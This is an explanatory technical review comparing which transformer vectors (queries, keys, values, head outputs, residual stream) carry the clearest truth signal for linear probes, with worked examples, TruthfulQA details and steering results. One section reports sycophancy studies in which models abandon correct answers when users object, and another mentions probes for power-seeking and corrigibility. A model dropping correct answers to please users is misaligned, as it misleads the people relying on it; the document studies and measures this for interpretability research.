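# Where a transformer's truth signal is clearest: queries, keys, values, attention heads and feed-forward layers compared

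## What are the candidate representations, and what counts as a truth signal?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and revises these vectors through a stack of layers, the last of which yields a probability for every possible next token. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Anyone with access to a model's parameters can inspect the vectors in the middle of the stack. Researchers have found that these vectors often contain a truth signal, a difference between true and false text that is large enough for a simple rule to tell the two apart.

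A transformer layer produces several kinds of vector, and studies disagree about which kind carries the clearest truth signal. Some of the disagreement is about the networks themselves, but probably a good deal of it comes from researchers using the same word for different vectors, labels or scores, so the terms need careful definitions.

### One token through one layer

Meta's Llama 2 7B is a convenient example because its layers have a simple structure and several of the probing studies use closely related models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the model keeps most of the architecture of the first LLaMA generation, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes for that generation. The 7B model has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and 4,096 numbers per token.

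Those 4,096 numbers are the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token and to which every layer adds something. Call it $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The layer starts by rescaling it, so that its entries have a typical size of one:

$$z_t = g \odot \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_i x_{t,i}^2}}$$

Here $g$ is a learned list of 4,096 gains and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The result, $z_t$, is the layer input. Each of the 32 attention heads then multiplies it by three learned matrices of its own, to get a query, a key and a value:

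$$q_t^h = W_Q^h z_t, \qquad k_t^h = W_K^h z_t, \qquad v_t^h = W_V^h z_t$$

Each matrix is 128 by 4,096, so each of these vectors has 128 numbers. The software stacks the 32 matrices of each kind into a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as the module list in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) shows. To get one head's query, a researcher cuts the stacked matrix's output into 32 slices.

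Queries and keys decide where a head looks. The head takes the dot product of this token's query with the key of every token up to and including this one, divides by the square root of 128 (about 11.3) to keep the scores from growing too large, and turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ts}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^h \cdot k_s^h / \sqrt{128}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t^h \cdot k_r^h / \sqrt{128}\right)} \qquad (s \le t)$$

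Before computing the scores, Llama rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the scores can reflect distance. The formula omits this step, as *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) also does for brevity. The omission is harmless in a written formula, but a probe could read a query either before or after rotation, and these are different vectors.

The head output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

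$$a_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}^h \, v_s^h$$

A query, key or value is computed from one token's layer input, whereas a head's output can come almost entirely from other tokens' values. For example, if a head at the last token puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the last, its output is 0.9 times the first token's value plus 0.1 times the last token's value.

So far everything has stayed separate by head. The output projection ends that. It multiplies each head output by a 4,096 by 128 matrix and adds up the 32 results, and the layer then adds the sum to the residual stream:

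$$o_t = \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^h \, a_t^h, \qquad x'_t = x_t + o_t$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same operation as concatenating the head outputs, which gives 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, and multiplying the result by one large matrix. In both versions, every entry of the attention output $o_t$ mixes all 32 heads, so no slice of it belongs to a single head.

The feed-forward layer comes last. It works on each token by itself. In the 2017 design it had two matrices with a simple cut-off at zero between them; LLaMA models use three, as *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes. With $u_t$ for the rescaled version of $x'_t$:

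$$m_t = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} u_t) \odot W_{\text{up}} u_t\right), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x'_t + m_t$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Some write-ups swap the names "gate" and "up", but the computation is the same. The inner vector is wider than the stream. It has 11,008 numbers in the chat version, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*. The next layer begins with $x_t^{\text{next}}$.

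That makes seven kinds of vector for a probe to read. Four are multi-headed, meaning they are split by head, and three are fused.

| Vector | Size at one token in one layer | Form | Locations in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 32 × 128 | multi-headed | 1,024 |
| Key | 32 × 128 | multi-headed | 1,024 |
| Value | 32 × 128 | multi-headed | 1,024 |
| Head output | 32 × 128 | multi-headed | 1,024 |
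| Attention output | 4,096 | fused | 32 |
| Feed-forward output | 4,096 | fused | 32 |
| Residual stream | 4,096 | fused | 64 (after attention and after feed-forward) |

The counts of keys and values hold for Llama 2 7B but not for most of the newer models in these studies. When a model generates text, it has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which slows it down. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) reduced this load in *GQA* with grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. This is the same as ordinary multi-head attention when each query head has its own group, and the same as the older multi-query attention when all query heads are in one group.

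Within the Llama 2 family, only the 34B and 70B models use grouped-query attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 8 key-value heads at every size. The 8B model has 32 layers, 32 query heads and 4,096 dimensions, like Llama 2 7B, but four query heads share each key and value. (Torop and colleagues write of "4 groups" in this model; four must be the number of query heads in a group.) For each token, the model has only 256 distinct keys and 256 distinct values. It still has 1,024 distinct queries, and 1,024 distinct head outputs because the heads in a group weight the shared values differently.

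The term "value vector" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to either attention or the feed-forward layer. In attention, a value is an activation of 128 numbers, computed anew for every token. But interpretability researchers often describe the feed-forward layer as a kind of memory, with keys and values of its own. Multiplying by $W_{\text{down}}$ adds up its 11,008 columns, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, in proportions set by the inner vector, and in that literature each column is a "value vector". These columns are fixed parameters. Only their proportions change between a true sentence and a false one, so researchers can't train a probe on the columns themselves in the usual way.

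### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from one of these vectors. The procedure hardly varies. Researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model on each, and save the chosen vector at one token, usually the last, since only the last token can draw on the whole text. They fit the classifier on most of the saved vectors and test it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to the first-generation LLaMA 7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs split four to one. It fitted a separate linear probe to every head output, read before the output projection. This gave 1,024 probes, each of which turns a weighted sum of 128 numbers into a probability.

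Torop and colleagues use something simpler still, the mean-difference probe, which needs no fitting beyond two averages. Let $\mu^+$ be the average vector for true text and $\mu^-$ the average for false text. The probe's direction is $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and it calls a new vector $x$ true if

$$\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^+ + \mu^-)\right) \cdot w > 0$$

which is the same as calling it true whenever it lies closer to the true average than to the false one.

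As a two-dimensional example, suppose three true statements give the vectors (4, 2), (5, 4) and (3, 3), and three false ones give (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 1). A vector's score is therefore twice its first number plus its second. The cut-off is 8.5, the score of the midpoint between the averages, (3, 2.5). All six training statements fall on the correct side.

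We can test the probe on four new items. The two true ones, (5, 1) and (2, 4), score 11 and 8, and the two false ones, (3, 1) and (1, 2), score 7 and 4. The probe wrongly labels the true item with a score of 8 as false, so its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, is 75%. The other common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores the cut-off and depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, with ties counting half. The true item scores higher in all four possible pairs here, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

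The same probe has a perfect AUROC but misclassifies a quarter of the items, because its direction is good but its cut-off is slightly too high. This can easily happen when the test texts differ from the training texts in a way that shifts all the vectors together. An accuracy from one paper therefore cannot be compared, even roughly, with an AUROC from another.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. In Li and colleagues' data, each question has on average 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers, so a rule that labeled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

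Both scores measure how well an outside observer can extract information from a vector, not whether the model uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024) make this distinction in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* and add that probes can pick up incidental correlations.

### TruthfulQA

Li and Torop both train truth probes on TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, then discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without filtering them. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which counts as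 false.

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so astrological claims fail. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. One outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of their labels, and they marked 6% of another outsider's answers as false, though they suspect that some of these mismatches were the outsiders' own mistakes. A probe with 98% accuracy on this test would therefore agree with a few labels that careful people reject.

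MC1 is a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA that measures the model's performance, not a probe's. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) describes how it works. Each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, and the model gets the point if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any of the others. Guessing would earn about 17 to 20%. The original 2021 TruthfulQA paper describes a different score, now usually called MC2, which is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, out of all the true and false reference answers.

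In January 2025, TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice format without seeing the question, using only patterns in the answers. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has two options per question, which Torop and colleagues use. But according to *judging by the cover*, a project page at the University of Utah, six surface cues such as word count, hedging and an opening negation still separate true answers from false ones in this binary version. This is a problem for probes too, because they read vectors computed from much the same answers, including their wording.

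### Three labels that all go by the name of truth

The most literal label is whether a statement is true. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, trained probes of this kind on the head outputs of Llama 2 70B chat, using simple statements about cities, companies, chemical elements and the like. They ran the model under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to lie, and the label stayed the same in both cases, because it belongs to the statement. (Honesty would be yet another property: they follow earlier work in calling a model honest if it avoids asserting what it does not "believe", whether or not the belief is correct.)

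TruthfulQA supplies a different label, as Li and colleagues acknowledge when they describe their target as "avoiding common human misconceptions". An answer gets the label if it avoids a particular error, even if it states no facts.

Another possible label is whether the model's own answer is correct. To get this label, a researcher has the model answer a question, grades the answer, and attaches the grade to the vectors from that run. The label depends on both the model and the question, so a small model and a large one can receive opposite labels for the same question, whereas a statement about the capital of France is true or false regardless of the model.

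The TruthfulQA question of whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack shows how the three differ. "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack" is a true statement and avoids the misconception. "I have no comment" also avoids the misconception, but it has no truth value and would fail with a grader who wanted the right answer. Correctness in the last sense applies to either reply only once a model has produced it.

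Results can differ widely depending on the label. For LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between a probe's accuracy at classifying answers given to it and how often the model's own answers were right. They take this as a sign that the model holds information it fails to express. That may be so, but the two figures come from different tasks. A probe that sorts answers into two classes would get about 50% right by guessing, while a model that has to compose an answer has no such baseline. The gap does show that we can't infer how often the model itself will be right from a probe's accuracy on reference answers.

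### Three meanings of "clearest"

Even if every study used the same label and score, "head outputs show truth more clearly than values" could mean three things: the best single head output beats the best single value, a larger share of head outputs reach some threshold, or all the head outputs together predict better than all the values together. The best-known figure from Li and colleagues, 83.3% accuracy for one head in layer 14, is a single-head result of the first kind. Torop and colleagues plot the second kind, the fraction of queries, values or head outputs that reach each level of accuracy.

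These three measures can easily disagree. For example, one kind of vector might be 90% accurate at one location and 55% at the other eight, while another is 75% accurate at all nine. The first has the better single location, but the second has a larger share of locations above 70% (nine out of nine, compared with one out of nine).

The combined score depends on whether the locations make the same mistakes, which neither of these measures captures. If the nine 75% locations err independently, a majority vote among them is right 95% of the time. The first kind stays at 90% even with the best possible weighting of independent votes, because its eight weak locations together never outweigh the strong one. But if the nine 75% locations all fail on the same items, voting gains nothing, so the second kind stays at 75% and the first kind scores higher.

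Comparing kinds of representation by their best single location favours kinds with more locations. If every probe's predictions were independent random guesses on a 100-item test, the best of 1,024 head probes would score around 66%, and the best of 32 attention-output probes only around 60%. A larger test set reduces this bias, as does choosing the best location on one set of items and scoring it on another.

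A share depends on the chosen threshold, and plotting the whole curve avoids this problem. In models with grouped-query attention, a share can also appear to rest on more measurements than it does. Torop and colleagues show the value results for Llama 3.1 8B as blocks of four identical entries, one for each query head in a group, so a share of the 1,024 entries rests on only 256 separate measurements.

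A probe that combines locations can have far more inputs than training examples. Concatenating all the head outputs of a 7B model gives 131,072 numbers per text, while the data of Li and colleagues has fewer than 6,000 labelled answers. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit its training labels perfectly even if they have nothing to do with truth, so a combined score means little unless the probe is trained with a method that limits overfitting and tested on held-out texts.

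## Do single attention heads show truth more clearly than the residual stream?

Looking for truth in single attention heads goes back to Li and colleagues, whose 2023 experiment probed only heads. Two later studies compared heads with the residual stream and got different results. In one, heads scored a few points higher. In the other, the two were level on two datasets, and the residual stream scored higher on a third.

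### How head-level probing began

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA to train probes on the 1,024 heads in LLaMA 7B, and many of the probes did no better than chance. In each layer, a small group of heads did better than the rest, and the strong layers were mostly early or in the middle. The 18th head in layer 14 was the best, with 83.3% accuracy. This pattern interested later researchers in heads because it suggested that a few specialised heads handle truth.

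Even for the best head, the outputs for true and false answers overlapped heavily when Li and colleagues plotted them. They also trained a second probe on the same head, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first probe's. The second probe still beat chance, so even within one head no single direction holds the whole signal.

The 83.3% is probably also slightly inflated. The data was split at random by answer, and TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, many of them rewordings of each other. Nearly every validation answer therefore had other answers to the same question in the training set. The best head was also chosen by its score on the validation answers, which favours heads that did well by chance.

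They worked with heads because they wanted to change what the model wrote while disturbing it as little as possible. Clarity had little to do with the choice. Earlier methods had edited the residual stream, which carries everything the model is computing. By editing heads instead, they could leave the irrelevant ones alone.

### From probing to steering

Inference-Time Intervention is the name of the steering method that Li and colleagues built on these probes. It has four steps:

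1. Rank all heads by the validation accuracy of their probes and keep the top $K$.
2. For each of these heads, choose a direction $\theta^h$ of length one. This can be the direction of the trained probe, or the one from the average false output to the average true output.
3. Measure $\sigma^h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
4. While the model writes an answer, shift the output of each chosen head at every new token, before the output projection:

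$$a_t^h \;\rightarrow\; a_t^h + \alpha\,\sigma^h\,\theta^h$$

The factor $\sigma^h$ scales the shift to how much the head's outputs typically vary along its direction. If $\alpha$ is 10 and the outputs typically vary by 0.3, the shift is 3. Li and colleagues had no theory for the best $K$ and $\alpha$, so they searched for good values by trial. A larger $\alpha$ makes answers more truthful but somewhat less helpful.

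The output projection is linear, so it turns these shifts into a fixed addition to the attention output. In each layer the addition is

$$\alpha \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{chosen}} \sigma^h\, W_O^h\, \theta^h$$

This vector is the same at every token of every text, so adding it to the residual stream after the attention layer would have the same effect. The heads therefore matter for finding the vector, but the method's success is not evidence that a head is a better place than the stream to apply it.

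Steering raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This was a considerable gain by the standards of 2023. Li and colleagues also report smaller gains on three other benchmarks. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded the answers, and a human check suggested that it slightly overestimated truthfulness. A model could score well on truthfulness alone by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so their main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The experiment does not settle whether the heads with the best probes are also the best ones to steer.

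### A lead for heads across many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had largely learned something specific to that dataset. With Llama 2 7B chat, a logistic probe was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA answers but averaged only 54.4% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A mean-difference probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%.

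They then looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect text on any task. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, including trivia, summarisation, paraphrase and sentiment. To make incorrect versions, they swapped in wrong options or had GPT-4 write plausible false answers. They trained the probe on 41 of the datasets and tested it on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task not in the training data.

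Their probe combines many heads. They first train one preliminary probe per head on the pooled training data. They then score all 1,024 probes on 100 validation items from each of the 41 datasets and keep the best one or two heads for each dataset. The same head can be chosen for several datasets, so this leaves at most 41 or 82 heads. Finally, they concatenate the outputs of these heads and train one new probe on the result. With 41 heads, the input has 5,248 numbers, not many more than the 4,096 in a single residual vector. Keeping more heads per dataset made the results slightly worse.

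On the unseen tasks, the logistic version reached 69.2% and the mean-difference version 70.5%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%, and fine-tuning the whole model as a judge gave 77.7%. Training the probe on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training it on 800, so the variety of the datasets seems to matter much more than their size.

Liu and colleagues chose head outputs over the residual stream because of a separate comparison. They trained both kinds of probe on 4, 8 and 12 datasets, once with head outputs and once with the residual stream, and measured accuracy on the unseen tasks. Head outputs gave higher accuracy in every case, by at least 3 points.

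This is the best direct evidence for heads, but the comparison was uneven. With four training datasets, the search could keep up to 40 heads per dataset, choosing the number from seven options, but it always kept one residual stream layer per dataset. Liu and colleagues reasonably explain that there are far fewer layers than heads to choose from. Still, the search could try 14 combinations of settings for heads and only two for the residual stream.

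The advantage of using heads was the freedom to combine small pieces from many places, not having more numbers to work with. With four datasets, the limits were similar, at 20,480 numbers for 160 heads and 16,384 for four layers of the residual stream. With twelve datasets, the residual stream could have had about three times as many numbers as the heads.

The cut-off is also a problem. As written, Liu and colleagues' classifier calls a text true when the weighted sum is at least zero, without first subtracting the midpoint between the two averages. If all the scores are positive, it calls every text true, however well the scores separate true from false. Zero must have been a usable cut-off on familiar data, since the mean-difference probe scored 77.1% on TruthfulQA. But on a new task, scores from the residual stream might shift more than those from heads. Accuracy would then favour heads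 even if both separated true from false equally well. Reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would have settled this.

### Level on two datasets, behind on a third

In *HalluTracer* (August 2026), Guo, Wu and colleagues report a comparison that does use AUROC. Their detector reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. In each layer, they train a probe on every head's output and keep the head with the best training score. They then take an unweighted average of the chosen probes' raw scores across all layers.

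To test the choice of representation, they kept this procedure and replaced the selected head in each layer with the whole residual stream. They used three sets of statements with true or false labels. TrueFalse has simple statements on topics such as cities and chemical elements. HaluEval2 and HELM are hallucination datasets (this HELM is unrelated to the Stanford benchmark suite of the same name). The AUROCs were as follows:

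| Model | HaluEval2: head | HaluEval2: residual | TrueFalse: head | TrueFalse: residual | HELM: head | HELM: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.877 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.884 | 0.907 |
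| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.887 | 0.907 |

On HaluEval2 and TrueFalse, the head-based detector and the residual stream never differ by more than 0.005, which is too small to mean much. Guo and colleagues report the head-based detector's score for Qwen2.5 32B on HaluEval2 as 0.840, 0.845 and 0.852 in different parts of the paper, a wider spread than the difference between the two methods. On HELM, the reported scores for the same detector and model stay between 0.885 and 0.887, and the residual stream leads by about 0.02 in all five models. I think this difference is real but modest.

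The similar scores are still a good result for heads, because in Llama 2 7B one head per layer does about as well as the whole residual stream while using 1/32 as many input dimensions.

The choice of head makes little difference, however. When Guo and colleagues picked a head at random in each layer, the AUROC stayed within 0.7 points (on a scale of 100) of the result for the best heads, in three models and on all three datasets. Averaging the top five heads in each layer instead of using the top one added at most 0.1 points. Using the worst head in each layer still gave 78.7 for Llama 2 7B on HaluEval2, compared with 80.8 for the best.

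That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads carry the truth signal and the many others are useless. Averaging must be part of the explanation, since 32 weak readings can combine into a good one. But the heads within a layer also overlap a great deal. On HaluEval2, the average correlation between the outputs of two probes in the same layer was 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. By a measure called effective rank, the 28 or 32 heads in a layer amounted to only about four to six separate readings. Any two probes that predict the label well will be correlated to some extent, so this doesn't show that the heads compute the same thing.

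Guo and colleagues do not explain why the residual stream does better on HELM, and their experiment doesn't establish which of two possible explanations is right. The relevant information may be spread over many heads, but then averaging five heads should have helped, and it barely did. The extra signal could also come from the feed-forward layers, whose outputs reach the residual stream without passing through that layer's heads.

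### What could produce both results

The two studies probably differ most in how they tested the probe. Liu and colleagues tested on kinds of task that were absent from the probe's training data, while Guo and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. Both results could therefore be right if heads and the residual stream separate true from false about equally well on familiar data but heads carry over better to new tasks. The uneven tuning and the cut-off at zero could also explain some or all of the 3 points.

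The studies also combine locations differently. Liu and colleagues search the whole network for useful heads and weight them with a new probe, so a layer with several good heads can contribute several times. Guo and colleagues take one reading from every layer, for both heads and the residual stream, which removes most of the advantage of having many heads. Using every layer also helps both methods, because neither depends on a single layer. For the head-based detector, averaging over all layers beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.55 to 5.15 points, with the largest gains on HELM.

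Token position probably matters less here. Liu and colleagues read the last token of the text, and Guo and colleagues read the last token of a prompt that contains the statement. By that point, the model has processed everything the label depends on. Each group also reads the heads and the residual stream at the same token.

Neither study compares the best single head with the residual stream at the best single layer, the comparison needed to test the claim about single heads. Guo and colleagues also did not report their residual-stream comparison on TruthfulQA, the dataset that made head-level probing popular. They used TruthfulQA with a different label, whether the model's own answer would contain an error. On that task, their averaged detector scored 71.2 to 81.0 across six models, compared with 63.4 to 74.6 for a probe in the style of Li and colleagues.

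### Do the same heads stand out in related models?

If certain heads specialise in truth, they should keep that role when developers train the model further. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Stays in the Family* on two families of models, each with a shared base. One family consists of Vicuna 7B, a descendant of LLaMA, and two models that add image input to it, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The other consists of Qwen2.5 and two multimodal descendants.

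Choi and colleagues label an answer truthful if it fits the context given with the question, which is a narrower test than truth about the world. In one example, the context mentions that the actress Isla Fisher was born in Oman, and the question asks which star of a certain film was born there. They train a probe on each head at the last token of the answer and score the head by the probe's accuracy, averaged over five splits of the data.

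They then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in two models. Within a model family, on the same or closely matched data, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that one model's scores perfectly predict the other's. When they scored Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants on different datasets, the correlations fell to 0.51 to 0.64. The correlations between Vicuna and Mistral 7B, which has a separate origin, were only 0.04 to 0.08.

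Mistral may still have such heads despite the last figure, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and head 18 in one model need not do the same job as head 18 in another trained from scratch. The high correlations within families are less surprising because further training hardly changed the attention weights, and nearly identical weights produce nearly identical vectors. By the measure that Choi and colleagues use, the average difference in weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The drop to 0.51–0.64 is more informative, since it suggests that a good part of a head's score depends on the dataset.

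Choi and colleagues describe the training vectors in two ways. They say they took the vectors after the output projection and cut them into head-sized slices, but elsewhere they call the same vectors head outputs. If the first description is right, every slice mixes all the heads in its layer, and the models inherit a pattern over blocks of the attention output rather than over individual heads. The correlations would probably be high either way.

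The scores carry over in practice, though the effects are small. Choi and colleagues used them to amplify high-scoring heads and weaken low-scoring ones. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture, LLaVA-NeXT improved from 87.7% to 88.3% with Vicuna's scores and to 88.2% with its own. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 86.9% to 86.7% with Vicuna's scores.

### Evidence from sycophancy, a related concept

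A model is sycophantic, in the sense used here, if it gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Sycophancy is a different property from truth, but the experiments on it compare the same kinds of vector. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model abandoned its answer from dialogues in which it kept it.

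In Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the feed-forward outputs peaked at 97.3% around layer 10. Genadi and colleagues show that the signal is concentrated in a small share of the attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, which have high accuracy. The residual stream's score leaves almost no room for heads to do better, although the paper describes the signal as most linearly separable in the attention activations. The scores may also partly reflect wording, since the paper's example of a model caving in contains an apology and its example of a model holding firm does not.

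Heads did have a clear advantage for steering. Without intervention, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers when challenged, and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 51.7%. Steering selected heads reduced these rates to 34.4% and 25.0%. Steering the residual stream had much less effect, giving 41.2% and 44.2%, even though its probe was nearly perfect. For Llama, even steering heads in a random direction worked slightly better than steering the residual stream, at 42.7%. As in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, though, head steering benefited from a search over how many heads to include.

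Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy directions with the truthful directions of Li and colleagues. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both. On average, the directions pointed slightly away from each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.22 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate, but Gemma gave in to objections about as often as before.

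## How do queries, keys and values compare with head outputs?

The studies of single heads all use a head's output, the last vector it produces. Two studies compare this output with the queries, keys and values, which the head computes earlier. Torop and colleagues used linear probes and found that a larger share of queries and values than of head outputs separated the classes well. *NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured only the length of each vector, and head outputs did best by that measure.

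### Linear probes favour queries and values

Torop and colleagues worked with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained a mean-difference probe on every head's query, value and output at the last token of the text. They plotted the fraction of locations that reached each level of accuracy on test questions. Gemma has 672 heads and 336 separate values, compared with Llama's 1,024 and 256.

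On TruthfulQA, noticeably more of the queries and values than of the head outputs reached high accuracy in both models. The results appear only as curves and heatmaps, so it is easier to see which did better than by how much.

It is also a little unclear what the TruthfulQA probes detect, because Torop and colleagues built two kinds of example and their description of the curves does not specify which they used. Each kind was built for one of their later steering tests. In one, a full answer follows the question. In the other, the question is followed by two options, randomly labelled A and B, and then a single letter. The wording of a full answer includes the surface cues that give away many TruthfulQA labels. Because a single letter lacks those cues, a probe that succeeds there must draw on the model's comparison of the two options.

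The other three concepts were power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (here, the willingness to accept a change to one's goals). Each text was a question followed by an answer that either showed the behaviour or rejected it. The ranking was the same for all three concepts in both models. This makes the TruthfulQA result more believable, but it also suggests that the pattern has little to do with truth in particular and more likely comes from how attention works.

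One possible reason is that the vectors draw on different tokens. The query and value at the last token are linear functions of that token's layer input, so they can hold no linear information that the input lacks, but many of them can inherit a separation between true and false texts that the input already has. A head's output depends on the tokens it attends to, which may be uninformative. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that heads in Llama-type models attend to the first token when they have nothing else to attend to. The first token is normally the same start marker in every text and can attend only to itself, so its value is the same across texts. A head that gives it nearly all the attention therefore has nearly the same output for true and false texts, although the head's query and value at the last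 token still vary.

If this is right, idle heads lower the share of good head outputs without making the best ones worse. Torop and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the best query, best value or best head output. They plot all three for power-seeking in Llama, and the classes are visibly separated in each plot. Their results therefore show how many locations of each kind work well, but not which kind has the single best one.

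### What a shift does to a query, a key or a value

To find good locations for steering, Torop and colleagues worked out how adding a fixed vector to a head's queries, keys or values at every token changes the head's output. A small example shows all three cases. Suppose a head at the last token can attend to two tokens, and its vectors have two numbers each. The query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If we leave out the division by $\sqrt{128}$, the scores are the dot products of the query with each key, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ and $1/(e+1) = 0.27$.

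| Change | Scores | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | (2.92, 1.08) |
| Add (2, 3) to both keys | 3, 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | (2.92, 1.08) |
| Add (0, 2) to the query | 1, 2 | 0.27, 0.73 | (1.08, 2.92) |
| Add (1, 1) to both values | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | (3.92, 2.08) |

Adding the same vector to every key raises every score by the same amount, here 2. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights and the output don't change.

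Adding a vector to the query changes each score by a different amount, depending on the key. Tokens whose keys point in the direction of the added vector gain attention at the expense of the others. If $\delta$ is the vector added to the query, the ratio between the weights on any two tokens $s$ and $r$ changes like this:

$$\frac{\tilde{A}_{ts}}{\tilde{A}_{tr}} = \frac{A_{ts}}{A_{tr}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (k_s - k_r)}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

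In the example the ratio starts at $e$, about 2.7. The shift multiplies it by $e^{-2}$, which leaves about 0.37.

If every value moves by (1, 1), the output also moves by (1, 1), because it is a weighted average of the values and the weights sum to one.

Torop and colleagues write that their arguments extend, with minor modifications, to models that rotate queries and keys. But the result about keys is exact only if the vector is added after the rotation. If it is added before, the rotation turns it by a different angle at each position, so the scores no longer rise by the same amount.

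Keys can hold a truth signal even though adding the same vector to every key has no effect. Suppose the last token's key were always (1, 0) for true texts and (−1, 0) for false ones. A probe on that key would never make a mistake, yet adding (1, 0) to all the keys would still change nothing. Torop and colleagues also probed the keys. In both models and on all four datasets, including TruthfulQA, probes reached high accuracy on a larger share of keys than of head outputs.

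The result also doesn't cover a shift of only some keys. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes KV Cache Steering, which adds vectors to the stored keys and values once the model has processed the prompt. Keys that the model computes afterwards aren't shifted, so attention can move between the prompt and the new text.

### Steering on TruthfulQA

Torop and colleagues tested steering in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. In the open-ended test, the model wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether it was both true and informative. They tuned the strength and the choice of heads or layers on 171 validation questions and scored the result on 243 test questions. The scores, in per cent, were:

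| Steered vectors | Llama: choice | Llama: open-ended | Gemma: choice | Gemma: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Residual stream after a layer | 81.5 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 79.4 |
| Head outputs | 78.6 | 67.1 | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| Layer inputs | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
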